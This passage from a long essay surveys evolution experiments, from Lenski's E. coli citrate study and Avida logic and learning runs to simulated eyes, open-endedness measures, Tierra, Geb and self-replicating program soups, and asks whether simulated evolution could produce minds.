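The longest such experiment began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They were genetically identical except for a harmless marker that separated them into two groups of six. Every day, as Lenski describes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the laboratory moves 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium, where the cells multiply until they run out of glucose. This hundredfold growth takes about 6.7 generations, since 2^6.7 is roughly 100. The laboratory also regularly freezes samples, which can be revived later.

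The medium also contains citrate, a possible food. *E. coli* normally cannot live on citrate when oxygen is present, and Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species. After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, cells in one of the twelve populations began to use citrate. Their descendants took over that population and diversified. The other eleven populations had the same citrate available, but none had evolved the ability to use it after 30 years, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

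There are two obvious explanations for one success in twelve. The ability might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could occur in any population at any time, or the successful population might have acquired earlier mutations that made the final step possible. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by reviving frozen cells from many points in the population's history, from the original ancestor onwards, and letting them evolve again.

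National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that in all three sets of replays, citrate users evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones. Under the first explanation, the starting date should have made no difference. The population's history had therefore raised its chances well before any cell could use citrate. Later genetic work identified some of the mutations responsible.

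Conway Morris calls this contingency genuine but "of only parochial relevance". He points out that most other microbes can use citrate and that wild *E. coli* sometimes acquires the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. But while the ability can spread from one lineage to many others in the wild, Lenski's populations had no plasmids and no other way to exchange genes, so each had to evolve it independently.

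The disagreement is partly about what counts as a run. Conway Morris is thinking of a whole biosphere, with countless lineages evolving at once, while Lenski's result is about one isolated population in a flask. Most digital worlds have been more like Lenski's flask. A designer could make success depend less on luck by running many populations and letting them exchange genes, but this would help only with innovations that a fair share of lineages can reach.

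### A complex function, with and without stepping stones

Digital organisms evolve much faster than bacteria, and a computer can record every ancestor. In Avida, a program for studying evolution, self-copying programs mutate and compete for processor time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to see how often evolution would produce a complex feature.

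Each population began as 3,600 copies of one program, 50 instructions long, that could only reproduce. A program earned extra processor time if it read in strings of 32 binary digits and put out the right answer to a logical operation. The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they match. For instance, 1100 and 1010 match in the first and last places, so the answer is 1001. The only logical instruction was NAND, which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions that move the digits around in the right order.

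In the main experiment, programs also earned processor time for performing eight simpler operations. NOT, one of the easiest, doubled a program's supply, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then removed some or all of the rewards for the simpler operations.

| Operations that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler ones | 50 | 23 (46%) |
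| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU all failed to evolve it, even though they tested more genomes, averaging about 21.5 million different ones each compared with 12.2 million in the main experiment. That is still a tiny share of the roughly 10^70 possible genomes of the starting length, so they were unlikely to find EQU without something to guide them. EQU may still have been within reach, because if each population had a 6% chance of evolving it, all fifty would fail in about one experiment out of twenty. But the chance was clearly far below the 46% seen in the main experiment.

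Nearly half the populations evolved the same function, EQU, and they all took different routes. None of the eight simpler operations was essential, since each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU. The lineages of these programs had gone through 51 to 721 mutational steps by then, although 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough.

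Some routes to EQU included harmful mutations. In the lineage the researchers examined most closely, 18 of the 111 steps leading to EQU were harmful. The last of these, one step before EQU, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, by more than half. Only two programs had this genome, but one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in that offspring, it could no longer perform EQU. Of the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of those, EQU could not work without it.

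These detours make evolution harder to predict because selection alone would never favour them. A crippled program usually dies out quickly, so a lineage can complete the detour only if it happens to get the next mutation in time.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate stages, and reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory that complex features build on simpler useful ones. The experiment is less useful for predicting what a new world will produce, because the researchers knew what they wanted and chose rewards that rose with difficulty, and nobody can yet list the equivalent rewards for evolving a mind.

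In experiments with living things, function is also more repeatable than the genetic changes that produce it. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, a 2013 study, found that the viruses' evolutionary history affected which genes changed but not the resulting traits.

### Learning, and getting by without it

Comparing strings of digits is a long way from having a mind, and associative learning is somewhat closer. In associative learning, an animal connects a signal with an event or an action, as a bee does when it learns which landmark means "turn left". A more open-ended kind of learning is one proposed sign of consciousness.

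Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, put Avida organisms on winding trails of nutrients. An organism gained points for each new piece of trail it visited and lost points for stepping off, and a higher score made its offspring run and reproduce faster. Each piece of trail carried a number. The number for "straight on" was always 0 and an empty square always read −1, so evolution could build those meanings into the genome. The numbers for "left" and "right" were picked at random when each organism was born and, in the first experiment, stayed the same for life. An organism could not inherit the meanings of these numbers, so it had to learn them.

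There were 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed in how predictable the start of the trail was. The first organisms in every environment could not move or sense anything.

| Environment | Start of the trail | Populations that finished the trail | Finished by learning | Finished by error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed turn | First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
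| Two fixed turns | First turn left, second right | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Nutrient cued | Number of straight pieces indicated the first turns | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Random start | First turns unpredictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(One population with two fixed turns finished by a mixture of error recovery and inherited guesses about the path.)

Most of the successful populations did not evolve learning. An organism that used error recovery always turned the same way at a bend, say right. If that took it off the trail, it stepped back and turned left. It made the same mistake at every left bend throughout its life. Such organisms typically scored around 80% of the maximum, while organisms that learned scored 97–99%. Eleven of the 150 populations in the first three environments, or 7%, finished the trail by learning, and a few more learned but did not finish.

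The random-start populations had everything that earlier theory considered necessary for learning to evolve: repeated choices, and signals that changed between generations but were reliable within a lifetime. Yet none of the 50 got past the first bend. Pontes and colleagues conclude that organisms first needed something predictable that they could evolve reflexes for. Where the early bends were regular, they rewarded an organism for moving, sensing and turning before it could learn anything.

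The researchers traced 21 lineages that ended in learning, and all of them evolved the same abilities in the same order: movement, sensing, reflexes for following the trail, and then learning. Ten of these lineages came from a second experiment with 900 populations, in which the signals for "left" and "right" swapped meanings near the end of the trail. Only 18 of the 900 populations (2%) evolved any ability to relearn the signals after the swap.

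The final step could be sudden. In one lineage, a single mutation made the organism store the current signal in memory after a mistake, and its score rose from 81% to 98% in one generation. The mutation could do this only because the organism's ancestors already had error recovery and the instructions for storing a signal, even though those instructions had no immediate benefit.

All the lineages that could learn on any kind of trail had first evolved error recovery. Most populations stopped at error recovery instead of going on to learning, probably because it was good enough. A short program that makes mistakes can outbreed a longer one that avoids them but takes more time to run. When the researchers cut each organism's memory from 26 numbers to 2, the minimum for the task, relearning evolved about as often as before, so lack of memory was not the obstacle.

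This result is more worrying for anyone hoping to evolve minds than the failures with EQU. The task was designed to make learning the best solution, and evolution could reach it, but usually produced a simple trick instead. There may be many more such tricks in a world without a task designed to reward learning.

### Finding the mutations that mattered

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) applied the frozen-sample method to Avida to find out when the populations that evolved learning became different from the rest. They first evolved 200 populations on a simplified version of the trail. Sixteen evolved reliable learning, while 140 relied on correcting their errors.

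They then chose four lineages that had evolved learning and took the ancestor at every 50th step, up to the 1,000th. They started 50 new populations from each ancestor and counted how many evolved learning. Once they had found the stretch in which the chance rose most, they repeated the procedure for every step in it and found that, in each lineage, one step raised the chance noticeably more than the others.

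| Lineage | Immediate effect of the key step | Change in the chance of evolving learning | Further steps before learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | Helpful | Rose from 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | Harmful | Rose by 64 percentage points | 26 |
| D | None | Rose by 50 percentage points | 8 |

These steps would not have stood out at the time. In lineage A, the mutation only made one instruction redundant, which later left room for a useful one. In lineage C, it destroyed the organism's existing, unreliable form of learning, which a better form later replaced. The chance could also fall. Lineage A had passed 50% once before, but later mutations dismantled machinery it wasn't yet using, and the chance fell back to 20%.

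Four lineages are too few to tell how common such jumps are. Ferguson and Ofria also chose them from populations that had succeeded, mostly because the lineages were short, so others may have climbed more gradually. Even so, the replays help explain how Gould and Conway Morris can both find support in the same kind of evidence. Learning had about an 8% chance of evolving from the original ancestor, but was almost certain to evolve from some of its descendants a few hundred steps later. The same outcome can therefore look contingent or inevitable, depending on where the replay starts.

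The same may be true of animal intelligence. The worm-like ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may have been like the later ancestors in lineage A, in that intelligence was already likely to evolve among its descendants.

Repeated runs can make up for a low chance of success in each one. If each run has an 8% chance of producing an innovation, the chance that at least one of 50 runs succeeds is about 98%. Getting several such innovations in a row is much harder, unless the designer can recognise and save each one.

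### Eyes that evolve to suit their task

The best experimental case for repeatability comes from vision. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, a collaboration that includes researchers at MIT and Lund University, evolved simulated animals whose eyes adapted to what they had to do. Each animal started with one eye containing one light receptor. The researchers set three tasks:

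- **Navigation:** get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls.
- **Detection:** find the "food" among similar-looking spheres, the rest of which are "poison".
- **Tracking:** do the same when the spheres are moving.

The researchers compared the eyes that evolved for two tasks, navigating and detecting food. After 50 generations, navigators typically had seven small eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Animals that had to detect food had two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each, much like a simple camera. This difference was consistent across five runs of each task, which started from different random seeds.

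Another experiment followed the evolution of lenses. At first, only the size of the pupil could change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which sharpened the image but let in very little light. After 30 generations, the researchers also allowed mutations in the shape and light-bending power of a transparent element in front of the receptors. Performance initially dipped because the early shapes were random. By generation 50 the elements had started to bulge like lenses, and they later focused light well enough for the pupils to stay wide, giving the animals images that were both sharp and bright.

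These results fit the repeated evolution of eyes in nature, but the researchers helped evolution a great deal. The animals had a programmed goal and started with a working receptor. Infobae, a news site, wrongly reports that they started out blind and had no programmed goal. Their genomes consisted of settings for features such as the number and position of eyes, the number of receptors, pupil size and lens shape. A mutation could add a complete eye or receptor in one step.

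The goals were explicit too. The formulas in *What if eye...?* gave navigators points for moving away from their starting place and gave the other animals points for getting closer to the food. Animals also got a bonus for reaching a goal and a penalty for hitting a wall. Each new animal received a neural network, so evolution did not have to produce its brain. The network's design could mutate, and a standard machine-learning method trained it from scratch for up to a million steps.

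*The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) lists four innovations that led to efficient eyes: pigments that respond to light, dark pigment that lets an animal tell where light comes from, folded membranes that catch more light, and optics that focus it. Dan-Eric Nilsson also worked on the simulation, which in effect supplied the first two from the start, because the original receptor responded to light from a limited range of directions. Of the four, only focusing optics had to evolve, and the researchers had provided an adjustable element for that purpose.

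The simulation is good evidence that selection repeatedly produces the same arrangement of eyes when the parts exist and the task is fixed. It can't show how often the parts themselves would evolve. Even the arrangement depended on what the designers included. The navigators' clustered receptors resemble the eyes of strepsipterans, an unusual group of insects, more than the compound eyes of most insects. Tiwary and colleagues suspect this is because their simulation left out some of the effects that make ordinary compound eyes successful.

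### Which traits come back?

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments and natural cases on both sides of the dispute. Its abstract, reproduced in Peaceful Science's *Replaying the Evolutionary Tape at WUSTL*, concludes that convergence is more common than many biologists expected but weakens as lineages accumulate differences. Jonathan Losos said in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that collecting more examples on each side is no longer useful, and researchers should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

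The experiments suggest that a trait tends to recur when few designs work well, each step towards it is beneficial, and the ancestor already has most of the parts. Simulated eyes met all three conditions. Physics allows only a few ways to form an image, every improvement in the image helped the animal, and the designers supplied the parts. EQU recurred only when the intermediate steps were beneficial. Using citrate was very beneficial once cells could do it, but the earlier mutations it depended on did not let cells use citrate even partially, so selection could not favour them for that ability. Learning evolved in few populations, even though there were beneficial steps towards it, because error recovery was a good alternative.

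Intelligence resembles eyes in some ways, since better learning and better memory can each be useful alone. Evidence from animals outside the human lineage suggests that evolution can repeatedly build on such improvements when the ancestors already have neurons. But there are many more ways to survive than to form an image. Plants, bacteria and parasites do very well without solving complex problems, and a larger brain uses more energy whether or not it brings enough benefit to make up for it.

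Selection for intelligence may also depend on the other organisms around. Any lineage that evolves eyes can use light, but outwitting rivals is useful only if there are rivals worth outwitting. A reviewer of Conway Morris's book *Life's Solution* makes a related complaint and asks for more evidence about the niches that supposedly exist "out there, waiting to be conquered".

Simple learning and problem solving therefore seem likely to recur in a fair share of runs, provided that the organisms start with something like neurons and live in a world that rewards gradual improvement. It is harder to predict how often human-level intelligence would evolve. It appeared once, late, in a lineage with a long history of its own, as did citrate use in Lenski's experiment. Researchers could thaw the ancestors of the citrate users and rerun their evolution to find out how much had depended on history.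 Nobody can do this for humans, and no experiment that started from a bare self-replicator has yet produced anything close enough to a mind to measure how often one evolves.

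## Does simulated evolution keep producing more complex organisms the longer it runs?

In the Avida experiments on logic and learning, researchers set a task with a known best solution, and a population that found it could improve little further. The first premise in the case for evolving minds depends on open-ended evolution, which continues well past anything the simulation's designer planned. Artificial life researchers have been trying to achieve it for more than thirty years.

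### Measuring open-endedness

Researchers don't agree on what "open-endedness" means in evolution. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, sort the published definitions into four groups, which equate it with endless novelty, evolution that has no maximum fitness to reach, ever-growing complexity, or life itself. Banzhaf and colleagues regard endless novelty as necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, and growing complexity as sufficient but not necessary. Bacteria, for instance, have kept producing new forms for billions of years while staying fairly simple.

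The older way of measuring open-endedness, evolutionary activity statistics, tracks how long the components of a population persist. A component can be a gene, a genotype or a species. It earns one point for every time step in which it exists, and it loses all its points if it dies out. The total for the population is its cumulative activity. In this toy world with three genes, gene A dies out after the second step and gene C replaces it:

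| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gene C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cumulative activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Nothing new appears after step 3, but the total keeps rising because genes B and C survive. Some of that survival may also be luck. To correct for this, researchers run a "shadow" population alongside the real one. Births and deaths happen at the same times in both, but in the shadow population the components they affect are chosen at random. If gene B lasts three steps in the shadow population and gene C lasts one, the corrected scores at step 5 are 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 1 = 2, for a total of 4.

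The computer scientist Alastair Channon uses a stricter test that also counts new activity. This is the activity of components that have just passed the point where luck could explain their persistence. A system passes if its total and median corrected activity grow without limit and its new activity stays above zero. The toy world fails because its new activity drops to zero once gene C is established.

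The correction can completely change the result. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the test with and without it to 20 runs of ToLSim, a grid world in which creatures eat each other and clone themselves. Each run lasted 2 million steps. Uncorrected activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. No run passed the corrected test, and new activity was close to zero in all of them.

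De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye and tracked only genes, so they acknowledge that ToLSim might pass if someone tracked species instead. But ToLSim's design suggests why it failed. Each gene is a particular value of a trait such as speed or lifespan. These values have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many possible genes, but a creature with a speed of 17 can't do anything that a creature with a speed of 16 couldn't.

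Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, propose a set of measures that includes complexity. They first discard every genome that has no living descendants after a set number of generations, and then ignore any site in the remaining genomes that makes no difference to fitness. From what is left they calculate four quantities:

- **Change:** how many of the genomes were absent from the previous sample.
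- **Novelty:** how many were absent from every earlier sample.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of useful sites in any one genome.
- **Ecology:** how diverse the genomes are, measured by Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if one genome has taken over and 1 bit if two are equally common.

In the earlier example of eight-digit strings scored by their number of 1s, each 1 raises fitness, so a string's complexity is the number of 1s in it.

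| Sample | Genomes with lasting descendants | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10010110 | – | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10110110 and 11010110, equally common | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 11111111 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 11111111 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Evolution has stopped by the fourth sample. Dolson and colleagues saw the same thing in simulated populations of bit strings on more rugged fitness landscapes. Complexity rose to 20 in populations with 20-digit genomes and to 100 in those with 100-digit genomes, then stopped increasing.

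Neither set of measures is fully satisfactory. Dolson and colleagues observe that it is fairly easy to build a system that gets the top grade for evolutionary activity but that no one would consider open-ended. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues object that researchers must choose the components in advance, although components can acquire new functions as they evolve. They also say that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida, which seems too harsh given the bit-string results.

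### Novelty, complexity and intelligence

Endless novelty can occur without growing complexity. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a family of very simple worlds built to have unlimited possibilities. In the latest world, an organism is a connected patch of coloured cells on a grid. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a random-looking number, scores every patch, whatever its size. The program repeatedly picks two patches and copies the higher-scoring one over the other, with occasional errors. Larger patches have vastly more possible arrangements, so a higher-scoring one should always be possible.

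On grids up to 300 cells wide, the patches typically stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, while the number of different patterns that had appeared kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off. On grids at least 320 cells wide, a single patch instead grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over most of the copying in 50% to 70% of runs.

These giants won by competing more often, not by scoring well. The program chose competitors by picking cells at random, so a patch with twice as many cells competed about twice as often and had more chances to be copied. In the runaway worlds, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. The giant patches do nothing except take up room, yet they would count as a huge increase in complexity if we measured it by size, as Horiguchi and Sayama do for convenience.

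Complexity can also grow while novelty declines. Dolson and colleagues ran Avida in a world that rewarded organisms for performing nine logical operations. Complexity was still rising late in the runs, although fewer and fewer new genomes appeared.

Neither quantity measures intelligence. A useful site adds one to an organism's complexity whether it helps the organism handle an unfamiliar problem or only makes it copy itself slightly faster. A simulated world might therefore pass every test for open-endedness and never produce anything more intelligent than a bacterium.

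### Tierra, Avida and Geb

Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, is still the best-known attempt to let evolution run with no goal. Ray wrote the first organism, the "ancestor". It was a program of 80 instructions that found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, claimed a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as a separate program. The programs took turns on the processor. When memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Random changes to the code created variation.

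The population then went through several stages:

1. **Parasites.** Some programs of about 45 instructions had lost the code for copying. They could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so they used their neighbours' copying code. Being short, they reproduced quickly.
2. **Resistance.** Programs that the parasites could not exploit became more common, and the parasites declined.
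3. **Hyperparasites.** Some hosts evolved to capture the processor time of any parasite that ran their code, and used it to copy themselves.
4. **Cooperation and cheating.** Programs appeared that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

Ray planned none of this, and it all evolved from a single ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also describes symbiosis among Tierra's programs. But the organisms did not keep getting more complex. Everything that evolved was a new way of getting copied, and much of the improvement came from shortening the code. Science and Culture, an intelligent-design website, quotes the physicist Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, as concluding that no further novelty emerged because Tierra's world "was too simple".

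Avida also starts with a handwritten ancestor. Dolson and colleagues compared Avida worlds with and without rewards for calculation, with 30 runs for each combination of world and population size. Complexity kept rising in the worlds with rewards. In the worlds without them, it rose quickly, then fell and levelled out, probably because selection favoured simpler and faster copying.

Channon's simulation Geb has done best on the formal tests. Its creatures live on a grid and have neural networks that develop from their genomes. They can move, turn, fight and reproduce, and no fitness function scores them. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe Geb as the first simulation said to pass the activity test. In 2019 Channon reported that the complexity of its most complex individuals kept growing, but only logarithmically, as he enlarged both the world and the maximum size of the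 networks.

Logarithmic growth has no upper limit, but it is extremely slow. Suppose that multiplying both the population and the maximum network size by ten adds five units of complexity. Adding 50 units would then require multiplying both by 10^10. Geb's result is therefore evidence that complexity doesn't have to stop increasing in simulated evolution, but also a reason to doubt that anyone could produce a mind by making Geb bigger.

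### Self-replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote the ancestor programs themselves, so their worlds can't show whether evolution would start unaided. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which replicators appeared in 40% of runs (*Computational Life*, 2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined program, which could overwrite parts of itself, and split it in two again. A replicator is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself.

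Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that replicators arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and each other, rather than through lucky starting conditions or random mutation. Replicators took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that were stopped after 128 rounds instead of 16,000, so few runs had started with one. Replicators also took over when the researchers switched mutation off.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes some of the same researchers, revises this explanation. The earlier study could detect a replicator only after it had taken over the soup. The new study tests individual programs directly and compares running the soup with generating programs at random.

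| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number made more common | 94,000 |

With a well-chosen mix of bytes, random guessing found replicators about 50 times faster than interaction between programs did. Programs still had to interact for a replicator to copy itself and spread. But the soup apparently wasn't assembling replicators from simpler parts in a way that outperformed random guessing. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the soup from building up code through many layers of copying and combining, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

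Replicators arise easily if the shortest possible one is short. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language with a single type of instruction, in which the smallest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, and a variant in which it took 25. Replicators never arose in either, even after billions of executions. The choice of language therefore matters for whether digital life starts by itself, but we can infer little from this about how far that life will evolve.

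Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, asked whether such replicators could also evolve to perform useful tasks. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own mathematical task, such as evaluating a quadratic expression. A program that gave the right answers was more likely to interact with a neighbour, but it reproduced only if its own code did the copying.

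The first successful replicators used nearly all of their 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because these replicators had no room for other code and overwrote programs that could calculate. Later, a more compact replicator took over. It copied itself with a few bytes built around the processor's block-copy instruction, and the spare bytes filled up with code for solving tasks. The compact replicator would have taken over even without tasks, since it survived mutations better, but the tasks made it take over sooner.

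Progress on the harder tasks depended on contact between niches. In 5% of interactions, a program's partner came from anywhere in the population, so code that had evolved for an easy task could reach a niche with a harder one. Programs in completely isolated niches never got beyond linear expressions. Cicala and colleagues also gave each task its own population of 524,288 programs, and these populations together solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Giving partial credit for nearly right answers didn't help.

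### Why do the runs stall?

Adami's explanation, that the world is too simple, fits the Avida results best. Organisms in a world with nothing to exploit become efficient at copying themselves and then stop becoming more complex. Adding tasks only postpones this, because an organism that can perform all nine tasks in a nine-task world has nothing more to exploit. Dolson and colleagues expect complexity to grow without limit only where the environment always contains more information for genomes to incorporate.

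Organisms might supply that information themselves by changing the world for each other. In Chromaria, a simulation by Lisa Soros, coloured creatures must find a place that matches their colour before they can reproduce, and settling there changes the colours that later creatures encounter. According to Dolson and colleagues, Soros found that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on three conditions: creatures had to meet some minimum requirement before reproducing, new creatures had to open up new ways to reproduce, and creatures had to control their own interactions with the world.

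Others blame a limited range of possibilities. A genome of 20 digits can't hold more than 20 useful digits, and Cicala and colleagues name the 32-byte limit as one reason for the ceiling on their results. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tierra's programs were free to grow longer and mostly got shorter, and ToLSim has infinitely many possible genes. More possibilities don't help unless selection favors organisms that use them.

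Another suggestion is that simulations lack transitions to new levels of organisation. On Earth, cells joined to form animals and plants, and some animals formed societies. Each time, the group became a new kind of individual. Most simulations fix what an individual is. In JaxLife, for example, every creature has the same body, and the programs of Cicala and colleagues cannot cooperate on a task. Hash Chemistry allows individuals of any size, but its giant patches have no specialised parts, so removing the size limit is evidently not enough.

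The remaining explanation is a lack of computation, which is the most convenient one for anyone hoping that a longer run will succeed. In JaxLife, creatures with neural networks gather energy, reshape the land, send messages and program robots that can in principle carry out any computation. Lu and colleagues varied the number of creatures to see how the results changed with computing power. No meaningful patterns formed when there were too few creatures, but with more, the creatures and robots built diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them.

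These patterns did not lead to steady progress. The main strip collapsed, and energy use fell after its peak. With 256 creatures, the largest number reported, energy use swung up and down as the population exhausted its main food source. In smaller populations the creatures' behaviour gradually became more sensitive to messages, but with 256 it hardly responded to them. Lu and colleagues think longer and larger runs would be interesting, and they may be right, since each run lasted only 65,536 steps on one graphics processor. But the creatures' neural networks have a fixed design, so longer runs could change the strength of the connections but not the size of the brains.

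In Hash Chemistry, small worlds stalled because of their edges, not their size. Runaway growth at first began only on large grids. Horiguchi and Sayama then joined opposite edges of the grid so that a growing patch was never cut off at the border, and runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including those on grids only 200 cells wide. Size also mattered less than structure in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, where dividing a population into connected niches achieved far more than giving a single task 32 times as many programs.

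More computation therefore seems to help if selection in the simulation already favors further complexity, and seems to do little otherwise. Several of the obstacles probably operate at once, so removing just one would probably have only a modest effect.

### Whose knowledge is it?

The physicist David Deutsch raises a more basic objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he doubts that any artificial evolution has created knowledge, meaning information adapted to a purpose. Suppose a robot's program evolves until the robot can walk. The programmer chose the robot's body, the set of instructions and the scoring rule, and probably adjusted them until the experiment worked. The knowledge of how to walk may have come from the programmer, with evolution filling in some numbers. Deutsch would be more impressed if random errors improved the program of a robot that nobody had adapted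 for the experiment.

Cicala and colleagues observed compact replicators that relied on a block-copy instruction human engineers had built into the processor. When the researchers removed it and two related instructions, the populations instead evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. The researchers passed each task's input to the program through a memory register, which they set to zero when programs interacted. This unintentionally signaled whether a program was being tested. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to check the register and stop early during tests, which saved running time.

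Nobody programmed that trick, so Deutsch's claim is too strong if it means that such systems contain only their programmers' knowledge. But the trick is tiny compared with what the researchers supplied, and he is right to ask where the knowledge in an impressive result came from. If a digital mind evolved only after its designers had provided brains, senses and a graded series of lessons, a good deal of its knowledge would have come from them.

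Science and Culture instead concludes from the same stagnation that evolution achieves little without guidance and that all these simulations "point to design". It argues that Tierra's organisms could have evolved many other strategies, so a simple world can't be the reason they stopped, and that a later version of Tierra spread over many computers did no better. It says Avida succeeded only because Adami and his colleagues rewarded each step toward the answer.

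This argument is right that nobody has yet shown that a world without designed rewards keeps producing more complex organisms, but that doesn't mean nature has the same weakness. Natural environments also reward intermediate steps, without anyone planning them. Rewards don't determine the route evolution takes either, since the Avida populations that evolved the hardest logical function all reached it differently. De Pinho and Sinapayen describe a 1997 comparison that found strongly rising activity and diversity in the fossil record but not in two artificial worlds. The failure of small simulations is therefore better evidence about those simulations than about the biosphere.

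### Complexity without selection

Even if someone built a world in which complexity kept rising, selection might play no part in the rise. Suppose 1,000 lineages all start at the minimum complexity needed to survive. In each period, every lineage becomes one unit more or less complex with equal probability, except that it can't fall below the minimum. After 100 periods, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum and the most complex one about 34. After 10,000 periods, the figures are about 80 and 340.

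Average and maximum complexity both rise, even though complexity brings no advantage. Biologists call this a passive trend, because lineages start near the lower limit of complexity and have room to spread only towards greater complexity. In a driven trend, selection or some other force pushes lineages in that direction. A passive trend also slows down, so running the example 100 times as long makes the lineages only ten times as complex.

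The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon go further in *Biology's First Law* (2010). They argue that complexity tends to increase even without a wall, unless selection or other constraints prevent it. They define complexity only as the number of different kinds of part an organism has, or how much its parts differ. For example, when a gene is accidentally duplicated, the two copies start out identical but pick up different random mutations. The organism then has two kinds of gene instead of one, even if the second does nothing useful.

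Their argument makes the first premise easier to defend but less valuable. Left alone, evolution may well produce complexity in this sense. But intelligence needs parts that work together to do something, so an accumulation of accidental differences is not a step towards it. Selection may also remove the extra parts because they use time and energy, as apparently happened in Tierra and in Avida without rewards.

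Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld is the most direct test of whether selection makes brains more complex. Its creatures see in colour, move, eat, fight and mate, and their genes determine the size and wiring of their neural networks. In 2008 Yaeger, Virgil Griffith and Olaf Sporns measured the networks' complexity with a formula that gives high values when different parts behave differently but still influence one another. They compared normal runs with runs that had the same timing of births and deaths but chose at random which creatures reproduced and died, much like the shadow populations in activity statistics.

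Early on, the brains' measured complexity rose faster in the runs with natural selection than in the runs governed by chance, so selection was driving the increase. It then levelled off in the runs with selection, apparently because the brains had become good enough for the world they lived in. In the chance runs, where behaviour made no difference to survival, complexity kept drifting upwards and eventually overtook the level in the runs with selection.

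## Does natural selection favour consciousness, or only useful behaviour?

In PolyWorld, selection made brains more complex only as long as the extra complexity improved behaviour. Selection may likewise favour conscious experience only as long as it improves behaviour, which would undermine the assumption that intelligent organisms will also be conscious.

### The core argument

The main reason for doubt is a short argument:

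1. Natural selection favours a trait only through its effects on survival and reproduction, which for a mind means its effects on behaviour.
2. Any useful behaviour that an organism produces with experience could also come from an organism without experience.
3. So selection cannot favour a conscious organism over an unconscious one that behaves in the same way.
4. So the evolution of intelligent organisms does not guarantee the evolution of conscious ones.

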